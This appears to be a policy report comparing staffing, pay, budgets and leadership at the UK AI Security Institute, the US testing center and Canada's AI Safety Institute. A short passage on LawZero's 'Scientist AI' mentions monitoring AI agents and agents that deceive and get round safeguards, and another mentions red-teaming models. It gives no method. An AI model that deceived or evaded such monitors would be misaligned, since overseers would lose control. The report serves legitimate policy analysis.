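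AISI could afford to pay more. Its budget is £66 million a year. If it had exactly 100 technical staff and paid every one of them the maximum, their salaries and pensions would cost about a quarter of that, before payroll taxes:

100 × (£145,000 + 28.97% × £74,605) ≈ £16.7 million

Computing, grants, contractors and other staff account for the rest. Raising the pay ceiling by half would cost the government roughly £7 million a year. The ceiling more likely reflects how much ministers are willing to let a civil servant earn than a lack of money.

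AISI's funding has also been stable. *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint, says the government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, enough for about three and a half years at the current rate. The New York Times gives a total of £360 million, presumably including money from before 2025. Either way, AISI has several times the budget of the US center. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times. The article does not give the period this money covers.

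Sunak created AISI, but it has kept its funding under Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham and survived the abolition of the technology department in 2026. Researchers who would have to give up a developer's salary or move to another country to join have good reason to care whether the job will exist in three years.

### Hiring rules and access to models

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality into technical posts and sponsor their visas. Its policy and operations staff must meet the ordinary civil service rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. The exception for technical staff probably helps recruitment more than any pay rise AISI could offer. It makes nearly everyone in the recruiting pool eligible for the initial hire and extends the pool to people who do not yet live in Britain.

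Technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews, including one with AISI's leadership. AISI says non-technical applicants don't have to answer in the rigid formats that the civil service often uses, and it adapts the technical process to each role and candidate. It has also tried "Class Approvals", which allow quicker hiring under the usual standards for interviews and oversight. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports this from an interview with Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI. The name suggests that officials approve a category of posts once instead of each post separately, but GovInsider does not explain how the procedure works or how much time it saves.

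Computing power is another attraction. AISI has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. A university researcher who wants to attack a large model thousands of times may value this access more than an extra £20,000 in salary.

Developers also let AISI test models before release. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States given access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. AISI's researchers still do not learn how developers train their models, so a researcher who wants to study training has a reason to prefer a company.

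AISI cannot promise its recruits access to every model. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A government spokesperson replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, but did not say whether AISI had received the Anthropic model. If developers withheld models regularly, AISI would lose one of its main advantages over a university laboratory.

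Hogarth also made heavy use of well-known colleagues to attract researchers. When he and Rajkumar were first recruiting in July 2023, one candidate doubted that they would get someone like Irving. After Irving agreed to join, Hogarth named him, Summerfield, Leung and Gal in his report and invited researchers who wanted to work with them to apply. The published headcounts are too coarse to show whether applications or hiring rose as a result. AISI went from 23 researchers to "over 30" in the next three and a half months, which could mean anything from a slight slowdown in hiring to a marked acceleration.

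### Obstacles inside the civil service

Wallich describes several ways the civil service still hinders AISI. Rigid promotion structures frustrate staff. Name-blind recruitment, which hides candidates' identities from assessors, and standardised interview panels can make it harder to recognise people with rare technical skills. Both practices exist to prevent favouritism, and they probably do more good than harm for most government jobs. But in a field with a few hundred qualified people, an expert on the panel may already know the candidate's papers, and hiding the name removes some of the best evidence of the candidate's ability.

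AISI's pay scale partly avoids the promotion problem, because a researcher can earn more through the allowance without a change in base salary. The research interviews and technical tests AISI uses in hiring should also help assessors identify strong specialists. Wallich's complaints may apply more to the wider civil service than to AISI's current technical hiring, and GovInsider gives no figures for how many people AISI lost or failed to hire because of the problems he describes.

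National security vetting is harder to get round. Its two lower levels, the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, the level for the most sensitive material, usually requires ten years. AISI does not require vetting for every role, but when it advertised for its misuse red team, it stated a strong preference for candidates who could pass the Counter Terrorism Check.

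A foreign researcher can therefore join AISI and test models, but may be unable to discuss the results in a classified meeting. Wallich says this keeps experts who have not lived in the UK for long from sharing their knowledge in these meetings. Someone who arrived from California in September 2026 would normally wait until September 2028 for the lower levels of clearance, and until 2036 for Developed Vetting. Few people are likely to stay that long in what some staff call a government "tour of duty".

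The rules let AISI recruit from almost anywhere in the world for ordinary evaluation work, but for work with secret intelligence it has to rely on people who have lived in Britain for years. Local talent therefore matters much more for the secret work, particularly on cyber attacks and biological weapons. Established London researchers and staff from GCHQ have an advantage in this work over equally good newcomers.

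### Departures

AISI doesn't appear to publish figures for staff turnover or for how many people leave to join developers. The known cases are mostly senior people whose moves were announced. David Krueger, an assistant professor who had helped set up the taskforce, returned to academic work in early 2024. AISI had announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director in October 2023, but at about the time Krueger left, she and AISI agreed to work together in other ways. Rajkumar left in August 2024 after two years in government, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Wallich now works for the Constellation Institute, an American nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers.

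More of the leadership changed in the second half of 2026. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford. By late November AISI's careers page described Irving as its former chief scientist and Gal as a former research director. In June AISI had presented four leaders by name and previous employer as its director, technology chief, chief scientist and research director. Of those four, only Summerfield had not visibly left his post.

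De Zoete and Burnikell wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as AISI's directors on 30 November. Both made their careers mainly in government and policy, although de Zoete has also founded a technology company. If respected researchers attract other researchers, AISI will find recruitment harder unless it replaces Irving with someone of similar standing. It is too early to tell whether this will happen, and a team with more than 100 technical staff depends less on one person's reputation than a team of 23 did.

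None of the former staff whose destination is known went to a developer. This is weak evidence that AISI keeps its staff from joining developers, since a junior engineer who left for Anthropic would probably attract no press coverage. Developers have good reason to hire AISI staff, who know how to break safeguards and have seen several companies' models before release.

Turnover determines how large a pool AISI needs in the long run. A team of 100 has to hire about 50 people a year to stay the same size if technical staff stay for two years on average, and about 25 if they stay for four. AISI's team grew by about 34 people a year between 2024 and 2026. Its careers page listed no open technical roles in late November 2026, which could mean that few people had left or that it had paused hiring while its new directors settled in.

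## The San Francisco Bay Area: the US center for testing AI models

The US center has an office in San Francisco. AISI planned one there in 2024 but no longer lists it. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the center tests, have their headquarters in the city. However, the center is far smaller than AISI and has far less money. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, and reports that staff have left and that the center has no permanent head.

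The difference in size is mostly due to funding. In December 2025 the center advertised a research post with a minimum salary of $120,579. Employing a hundred people at that salary would cost $12.1 million a year, more than the center's whole allocation, even without benefits or computing. Low pay, a citizenship rule and political turnover also make the posts harder to fill, but the center was small before most of the political trouble began.

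### Three names and no official headcount

The Biden administration created the center as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The commerce secretary appointed five people to its leadership in April 2024 (Cooper, 2024, *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*). Two came from the Bay Area: Paul Christiano, the founder of a research nonprofit, and Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford. Only Christiano was appointed to oversee model testing.

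Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 put the institute's future in doubt. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute had been bracing for changes, although a draft press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

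The center's current name, CAISSI, includes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The name changed in the late summer of 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes officials using the old name at a House hearing in July, and the center's careers page had the new one by 30 September. The center kept testing models under all three names, so neither name change explains its size.

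Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department appears to have published a headcount for any of these periods. LawAI's 2025 figure of slightly over 20 is the best available. The only figure for July 2026 is a ratio from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which puts AISI's staff at more than three times the center's. If Transformer put AISI's staff at about 100, as the New York Times had in May, the center had fewer than 34 people. If it counted all of AISI's staff, perhaps 200, the center could have had up to about 66.

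The center's finances make the lower number more likely. The middle of the salary range it advertised in December 2025 is about $158,000. If benefits and payroll taxes add 35%, each employee costs about $213,000. Suppose the center spends half its money on staff. The $10 million allocation and the $15 million that Transformer reports for 2026 would then pay for:

$5 million ÷ $213,000 ≈ 23 people

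$7.5 million ÷ $213,000 ≈ 35 people

The figure of half is a guess, but AISI spends at most a quarter of its budget on technical salaries. The center probably had between 20 and 35 staff in mid-2026. It may have fewer now, since the Associated Press reports departures but doesn't say how many.

| Period | Name | Money for the year | Evidence on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | $10 million, from FedScoop | Five leaders in April, from Cooper |
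| 2025 | US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI | $10 million, from FedScoop | Slightly over 20, from LawAI |
| July 2026 | CAISI | About $15 million, from Transformer | Less than a third of AISI's staff, from Transformer |
| November 2026 | CAISSI | $10 million, from Associated Press | Departures, but no number, from Associated Press |

These numbers leave out evaluators elsewhere in the American government. The center leads a taskforce on national security testing whose members include the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, according to a March presentation by NIST (2026). Specialists from these agencies help test models for cyber, chemical and biological risks. AISI borrows expertise from British security agencies in a similar way, so comparing the two headcounts is still reasonable.

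### Hiring from December 2025 to September 2026

The center began a recruiting drive in December 2025. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* described it as "a startup within government" and invited software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts and measurement scientists to fill in a short form. The options included ordinary federal jobs, guest researcher posts and collaborations with nonprofits.

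The center had one federal job open at the time, for an AI research scientist to design evaluations, test systems in real use and check whether benchmarks and automated scoring were reliable. The salary was between $120,579 and $195,200, and applications were open from 4 to 29 December, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. NIST did not post the notice on its own website until 19 December, so anyone who first saw the job there had ten days, including Christmas, to apply.

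This vacancy comes close to the comparison between offices needed to test the local-talent theory's third prediction. The successful candidate could do the same job, on the same salary range, in Washington or San Francisco. But NIST doesn't seem to have announced how many people applied for each city or where the person it chose now works.

The center can also skip parts of the usual federal hiring process. On USAJOBS, the government's recruitment website, it advertised a post under "direct-hire authority" in the team that assesses frontier models. This authority lets an agency appoint any qualified applicant without ranking candidates or giving preference to veterans. NIST has it for occupations in which it faces a "severe shortage of candidates".

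That phrase describes NIST's difficulty in attracting applicants, so it is evidence that few skilled people are both eligible for the jobs and willing to take them, not that the United States lacks evaluators. It may not refer to evaluators in particular, because the federal government classifies these posts as jobs for IT specialists, a much broader occupation.

The formal requirements are also modest for such rare work. At the lower of two grades, the frontier team asks for a year of specialised experience that shows a technical understanding of machine learning or software engineering, and a degree doesn't count towards that year. According to its USAJOBS notice, the team that studies the security of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) accepts experience in any one of three areas: software for running or evaluating models, research on machine learning or attacks on it,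 and cyber security. An engineer who has never worked on a frontier model could meet these requirements, although the center may well choose someone who has.

Other terms are less attractive. Recruits must pass a drug test, and the center may require a one-year trial period. When it ends, they lose the job unless an official certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". The center can then extend the appointment to up to four years without a new competition. A researcher who leaves a secure job at a developer takes a risk under these terms, particularly while the center's leadership keeps changing.

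Recruitment was still a problem three months after the drive began. In its March presentation, NIST asked its outside advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster. Yet by 30 September 2026, CAISI's careers page listed all six of its teams as closed to applicants, including the cyber, chemistry and biology, and agent security teams.

The center had a severe shortage of candidates and then stopped looking for any, most likely because it had run out of money or was waiting for a new director. It may also have filled its posts, but its staff was so small that this would only mean it had few posts to fill. The date slightly supports a lack of money, since 30 September is the last day of the US fiscal year. However, a hiring pause alone is weak evidence of trouble, because AISI also had no open technical roles in late November.

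### The pay gap with developers

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House hearing in July that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could attract talented people for "tours of duty", which he said required resources. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, pay caps and slow hiring make the government uncompetitive with industry.

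METR, a nonprofit, advertises a top salary of $503,000, about 2.6 times the top of the center's range. AI developers can also offer shares that may be worth far more than the salary. People in San Francisco can choose among these offers without moving, and they have to pay the city's rents out of whichever salary they accept.

But AISI faces a similar gap and has still hired more than 100 technical staff. Its ordinary maximum salary of £145,000 (about $195,000) is almost the same as the center's. The center's minimum is higher, at $120,579, compared with £65,000 (about $87,000) for AISI's most junior recruits. The center's range comes from a single vacancy, and other posts may have different salaries. Even so, the two governments' offers are close enough that pay can't explain why AISI's team is at least three times as large as the center's.

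As at AISI, the pay gap probably puts off experienced researchers more than people at the start of their careers. Higher salaries would help attract experienced staff, but with the same staff budget, a 50% increase in average pay would reduce the number of people the center could employ by a third.

### The citizenship rule

The citizenship rule probably halves the center's recruiting pool nationally. It may exclude an even larger share of researchers in the Bay Area, where developers recruit worldwide. No one appears to have published what share of San Francisco's AI researchers are foreign nationals, or how many applicants the center has turned away because of the rule.

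Based on the earlier figures, at most 145 to 725 people in San Francisco have trained, attacked or evaluated frontier models. If half of them are citizens, about 70 to 360 are eligible. A center with 30 staff, hiring only in the city, would need 8% to 43% of them. A team of 100 would need 28% at the high estimate, and at the low estimate the city would have too few eligible people. In practice the center can recruit across the country and has an office in Washington, so the citizenship rule should not prevent it from filling its current number of posts.

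The rule would therefore matter more if Congress gave the center enough money to grow. It also hurts the hiring of top experts more than one would expect from these numbers. If only ten people in the country know how to test for a particular risk and six of them are foreign, the center has to choose from the other four, all of whom may prefer to stay in their current jobs.

Employing citizens also has an advantage, because they can usually get security clearance more easily than foreigners. The center's agreements with developers support testing in classified settings (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*), and its evaluators are more likely than AISI's to be able to discuss their own results in classified meetings.

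### The budget

AISI has between six and nine times as much money as the US center, depending on whether the center's loan is included. AISI's £66 million is worth about $89 million at recent exchange rates, nine times the center's $10 million allocation from Congress. The Associated Press' figure of "one-eighth" is close to this. Transformer's figure of "almost six times" also includes a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, which the center is spreading over two years. The loan brings the center's total to about $15 million in 2026, and $89 million is 5.9 times that.

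The loan is useful for buying computing power or software, but a manager would be unwise to rely on it when offering someone a four-year job. Congress gave the center $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same amount as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. Over those three years, developers released several generations of more capable models, and testing them became more complicated.

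Estimates of the funding the center needs are close to AISI's budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculates that the center needs at least $84 million a year to carry out the tasks the Trump administration gave it in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and the center's main advocate in the House, puts the figure closer to $100 million. IFP is campaigning for more funding, so its estimate may be high, but even half of it would be four times the present allocation.

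Obernolte's bill to make the center permanent would provide only $20 million a year, less than a quarter of AISI's budget. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte tried to raise the sum to $100 million but failed, for which there are two explanations that may both be true. FedScoop reports that he withdrew his amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. According to Transformer, a procedural rule prevented members from exceeding the $20 million ceiling set by the House Committee on Appropriations.

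The center's small budget seems to be a cause of its poor recruitment rather than a result. If the center had left posts empty and returned money each year, Congress would have had little reason to give it more, but no report of the hearing or the committee debate mentions unspent money. Lawmakers from both parties argued that the center had too little, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. OpenAI, one of the companies the center tests, has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

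Of the four constraints, the budget has the clearest effect, because it sets a limit that better recruitment could not overcome.

### Political turnover

The center had three heads between April and July 2026. The White House forced out Collin Burns within days of his arrival. His successor, Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department during Trump's first term, resigned after about three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) first reported the resignation on 20 July, and the Commerce Department confirmed it without giving a reason.

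The job then passed to Arvind Raman as acting director, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Raman was already the full-time director of NIST. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that he is an engineer and a former dean at Purdue University, so the center has a scientist in charge. But an acting head who also runs the parent agency would struggle to make long-term promises to recruits, and in November the center still had no permanent director.

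The administration has also reduced the center's independence. In June 2026 it stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. At the end of that month the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter from the senator asking two White House officials to allow the research to be published wherever possible. The restriction may not have been complete, because NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June.

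For researchers, the right to publish partly makes up for a lower salary. The center's December 2025 job advertisement listed "research papers for publication" among the team's work. Someone who took the job for this reason would have had about half a year to publish before the restriction. Published work also makes it easier to find the next job, which matters to people on temporary appointments.

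In October the White House moved to take more direct control of the center. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information, describes a plan to transfer three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and it is unclear whether the three officials, about a tenth of the center's staff of roughly 30, have moved.

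Working closely with the White House does not necessarily deter recruits. AISI advertises its direct access to the prime minister's office as a benefit, and some people told the Associated Press that the new arrangement could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Applicants would have to weigh these possible benefits against critics' fear that officials will tone down findings to suit technology companies. So far, the ban on publication supports the critics.

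The center's appeal to recruits also depends on how much influence they would have. According to Transformer, the center was only marginally involved when the administration restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in June. It seems to have tested Mythos days before the decision, but the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among people close to the president. If this is typical, the government can ignore evaluators' work even when it is excellent.

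It is hard to tell how much any of this has reduced the center's staff, because nobody has published a list of the people who left or their reasons. AISI also lost several leaders in the second half of 2026, and there is no sign so far that its technical team has collapsed. But it had a replacement ready when its interim director left, and it had a far larger team than the center to absorb the loss.

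The upheaval of 2026 can help explain the center's departures and hiring pause, but the center was already small. Congress set its allocation at $10 million when Joe Biden was president, and LawAI counted slightly over 20 staff in 2025, before Burns, Fall or the publication ban. Weak political support over a longer period better explains both the center's small size and the upheaval, because it leaves the budget flat and makes it easy for officials to change the center's leaders and rules.

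The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and it signed testing agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. The center's technical staff is widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington, according to Transformer. The center can therefore attract good people and offer them access to models that few outsiders see, but it lacks the money to employ many of them.

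### Nonprofits as rivals and partners

Bay Area evaluators who don't want to work for a developer can join a nonprofit such as METR, which has about 35 employees, roughly as many as the whole US center. METR pays much more than the center and can hire foreigners who have the right to work in the United States. It also publishes its results, subject to its agreements with developers. For someone who cares mainly about testing frontier models, the center seems to offer nothing that METR doesn't, except access to classified information and government authority.

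METR has hired only some of the people the government might have hired. By the rough estimate above, its 35 staff equal 5% to 24% of the number of people in San Francisco with frontier experience, and some of the staff do other kinds of work. Most people with the right experience presumably still work for the developers. No survey shows how many evaluators the Bay Area's nonprofits employ, or how many of them the center has tried to recruit.

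Government teams are likely to face more competition from outside evaluators for the same few specialists. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have been promoting independent firms that check developers' safety practices. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, told the Associated Press that this leaves government evaluators with an "unclear mission". Companies can restrict what independent firms see or stop using them, but the center's agreements with developers are also voluntary.

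NIST's presentation lists METR among its partners, along with the research organisations RAND and SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon University and the San Francisco company Scale AI. The partnership agreements give the center access to private benchmarks and data, and allow it to share benchmarks it has improved. In October 2026 Scale released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership, which should help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

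Such partnerships save the center some of the work of writing tests, but they are a poor substitute for its own staff. Someone inside the government still has to run the tests on unreleased models, find out why a model failed and explain the result to officials who may hold secret intelligence about the threat. A small team can also work with only a limited number of partners at once.

The center could try to hire its partners' evaluators instead, but it would soon run out of money. Hiring all of METR's roughly 35 employees at the center's top advertised salary would use up $6.8 million of the $10 million the center gets from Congress, even though most of them would probably be taking a pay cut.

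## Montreal and Toronto: the Canadian AI Safety Institute

Canada has mostly paid researchers to study AI safety at the universities and institutes where they already work, instead of hiring them as government evaluators. The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 as an office in a federal department, and more than half of its first budget went to a research programme outside government. Two years later, the institute does not appear to have published a staff figure or announced any pre-release test of a frontier model.

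Canada has about 60% as many NeurIPS first authors as Britain. Britain's AISI has 100 or more technical staff, so the Canadian institute would have about 60 if team size were proportional to the research community. It probably has far fewer, but the government doesn't seem to have advertised dozens of evaluation posts and failed to fill them. Canada is therefore better evidence of how a government may choose to use its researchers than of how hard they are to recruit.

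### How the institute works

An office in the federal innovation department leads the Canadian institute, coordinates policy and deals with similar institutes abroad, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a ministerial briefing for questions in Parliament. Most of the research happens outside this office. The National Research Council, the government's research organisation, carries out projects the government chooses. CIFAR, which also runs Canada's programme of AI professorships, gives grants to researchers who propose their own projects.

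The NRC's programme was meant to focus on government priorities such as cyber security and national security (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). By late 2025 the Canadian institute had started 13 projects through the NRC, only some of which resemble AISI's work. They cover deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks and evaluations for AI models.

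CIFAR works closely with the three national AI institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. Two professors direct its safety programme: Catherine Régis (Université de Montréal and Mila) and Nicolas Papernot (University of Toronto and Vector). A research council of nine other members advises them. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reports that the members came from the three institutes, the NRC and the University of British Columbia, and included CIFAR's head of AI strategy.

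Most of the people who set the programme's priorities therefore work for organisations that can receive its money. This is hard to avoid in such a small field, and they know better than most officials which researchers could do the work. But the arrangement gives the government limited control over what CIFAR's researchers study.

### Grants and staff scientists

The federal budget of April 2024 gave the Canadian institute C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, compared with over C$110 million a year for AISI at recent exchange rates. CIFAR received C$27 million of the Canadian funding, which left C$23 million for the NRC and the department. According to *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024), CIFAR's share would pay for research projects and help the three national institutes hire staff scientists to work on safety.

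In 2025 CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects with more than 55 experts, as Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, reports. Ten of the projects had one-year grants, typically of C$100,000. The other two were networks of researchers, which could each receive up to C$700,000 over two or three years. If both networks received the maximum, the amounts add up exactly:

10 × C$100,000 + 2 × C$700,000 = C$2.4 million

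The C$2.4 million appears to have consisted entirely of project grants, with the staff scientists' salaries coming from another part of CIFAR's C$27 million.

The grants come to less than C$44,000 per expert, and in the two networks that amount has to cover more than a year. It might support a graduate student or a few months of a researcher's time, but not a full-time evaluator, so the 55 experts are not comparable with AISI's 100 technical staff.

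Few of the projects CIFAR has publicised involve the dangerous capabilities that AISI tests for. One team is building a system to help civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns. The two networks study AI-generated evidence in the courts and how models treat speakers of minority dialects. Mila has set up a studio to research the risks of companion chatbots. Vector's study of 11 leading models comes closest to AISI's work, but it measured reliability and accuracy, not whether the models could help someone build a weapon.

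Régis and Papernot chose to start with known and emerging risks and leave longer-term threats to humanity's survival for later. The topics therefore show little about whether Canadian researchers could test for dangerous capabilities if the government asked them to.

The staff scientists' work is closer to model evaluation. *Amii Trust & Safety* (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026) describes Amii's five-person safety team, which has a leader, two applied research scientists, a machine-learning engineer and a postdoctoral fellow. The team studies weaknesses in frontier models and ways to design and test safeguards, much as AISI's misuse red team does. It had produced little by the end of 2025 because it spent the year mainly on recruiting and choosing its research questions.

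Mila and Vector don't appear to have published the size of their safety teams. If each has about five people, like Amii in Edmonton, the three institutes together have about 15 people working on safety. None of them are government employees, and a third would be in Edmonton rather than Montreal or Toronto, which have Canada's largest AI communities.

The national AI strategy of June 2026 promised the Canadian institute another C$50 million. The Prime Minister announced that the institute would expand its ability to carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). A summary by the law firm Blakes also lists technical research and the monitoring of new risks. Neither source gives the period the money covers or how much of it will pay for government staff. If all of it went to staff over five years, it could employ about 50 people at C$200,000 a year each, including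 overheads, but it could instead pay for many more grants.

Other parts of the strategy suggest that the government still prefers to fund researchers outside its own departments. It promised roughly 70 more research appointments through CIFAR's professorships, according to BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. These professors may develop useful methods for testing models, but a minister can't assign them to test a particular model.

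In December 2026 Evan Solomon, the AI minister, announced C$2 million for the Canadian institute's research on cyber defence. Days earlier the government had disclosed an attack on some of its systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations (Global News, 2026). The money is for new defences, more secure AI agents, earlier detection of threats and a better understanding of attacks that use AI. Solomon did not say whether government staff or outside researchers would do the work.

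| Date | Amount | Recipient | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | C$50 million over five years | The Canadian institute | Launch and first programme | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| November 2024 | C$27 million of the above | CIFAR | Research projects and staff scientists | Hemmadi |
| 2025 | C$2.4 million of CIFAR's share | 12 research projects | Grants | Davidson |
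| June 2026 | C$50 million | The Canadian institute | Evaluations, research and monitoring | Blakes |
| December 2026 | C$2 million | The Canadian institute | Cyber security research | Global News |

### LawZero

Canada's largest commitment to AI safety went to LawZero, a nonprofit launched in June 2025 by Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila and one of the best-known researchers in machine learning. LawZero has secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit. Canada's share is C$150 million, according to *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (Karadeglija, 2026). That is three times the Canadian institute's original five-year budget and about 60 times what CIFAR awarded in grants in 2025.

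LawZero is building "Scientist AI", a system intended to monitor AI agents and keep them within limits. Many of the people who could do this work could also test companies' models for a government. Designing such a monitor requires knowing how agents deceive and get round safeguards, and a government would want its evaluators to know this too.

LawZero began inside Mila, and many of its researchers have ties to the institute. A government evaluation team in Montreal would probably compete with LawZero for staff. LawZero offers the chance to work with Bengio, and it plans its own computing infrastructure in Canada, an office in Berlin and a larger international research team. It is unclear how its salaries compare with the federal government's. There is no evidence that LawZero has taken staff from the Canadian institute, which may have had few technical staff.

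The Canadian government helped create this competitor, LawZero, perhaps for good reasons. Public money may keep researchers in Montreal who would otherwise leave for California, and some of them might later work for the government. But LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from government pressure. Mark Schaan, a senior official in the innovation department, told members of parliament that the government had a good relationship with LawZero, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. LawZero may therefore be willing to help in an emergency, but the relationship doesn't give a minister the right to assign its staff.

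### Evaluators inside the government

Neither the department nor the NRC appears to have published how many people evaluate models for the Canadian institute. Its website, Canadian AI Safety Institute's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, mentions "in-house expertise" but gives no number. The original budget suggests a low one. The C$23 million left after CIFAR's share comes to C$4.6 million a year. If half of that pays for staff at C$200,000 each, including overheads, it would employ:

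C$2.3 million ÷ C$200,000 ≈ 12 people

Both the half and the C$200,000 are guesses, and some of the 12 would work on policy or international relations. The NRC may also lend the projects researchers it pays from other funds. The actual number of evaluators could be a handful or a few dozen, but this budget would not fund a team of AISI's size.

The department and the NRC are both headquartered in Ottawa, about 200 kilometres from Montreal and twice as far from Toronto. The NRC has laboratories in other cities, and it is unclear where the staff on these projects work. If most of them are in Ottawa, a researcher in Toronto or Montreal would have to move or work remotely to join them, but could apply for a CIFAR grant without doing either.

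The Canadian institute's methods were still at an early stage in 2026. In February Schaan told a Senate committee that Canada needed to help develop tools to evaluate risks such as chemical and biological weapons (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). By then AISI had been testing models for more than two years. In July the Canadian institute published its first blog post on evaluation, about the information evaluators should share with their results.

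### Tests of AI models

A senior official told Hemmadi that when the Canadian institute opened, the government had not decided whether to seek access to models before their release. No pre-deployment test appears in the published accounts of the institute's work since then. It might have carried one out in secret, but governments that test unreleased models usually announce at least their agreements with the developers.

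The Canadian institute covered Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu in joint multilingual evaluations led by Singapore and Britain. It also helped publish joint test results at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Canada's large immigrant communities help with this work, because a test in Telugu needs speakers who can tell when a model's answer is wrong or harmful. But testing a model in another language takes much less experience with frontier models than finding out whether it can break into a network.

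It also signed an agreement with Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models for businesses, to work together on safety research and testing. This could give it early access to Cohere's models, but not to those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Before the launch, Cohere's head of government affairs, Melika Carroll, told Hemmadi that start-ups would be more willing to take part if the tests covered customers' concerns, such as privacy, security and bias. Evaluations designed to attract such companies would probably leave out many of the dangers that AISI studies.

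The Canadian institute's closest known contact with a frontier developer came after a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter from ChatGPT because of worrying conversations but had not told the police. Solomon met the company's leaders and asked the institute for technical advice.

Accounts of the request differ. According to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026), the government said the Canadian institute would examine OpenAI's model. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* describes a review of a report that OpenAI had promised on its systems for identifying dangerous users. BetaKit's version fits better with Solomon's announcement in April that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing its own report.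 Reviewing a company's rules for contacting the police requires some technical knowledge, but it does not test what a model can do.

The case shows that a minister can give the Canadian institute an urgent task involving a particular company. The government could not have relied on a grant-funded professor in the same way, because a professor is free to refuse.

The federal government gained access to Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026 through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). The centre is part of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reports that Canada joined roughly 200 participants in a programme for finding weaknesses in important software. AISI had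 published an evaluation of Mythos in April.

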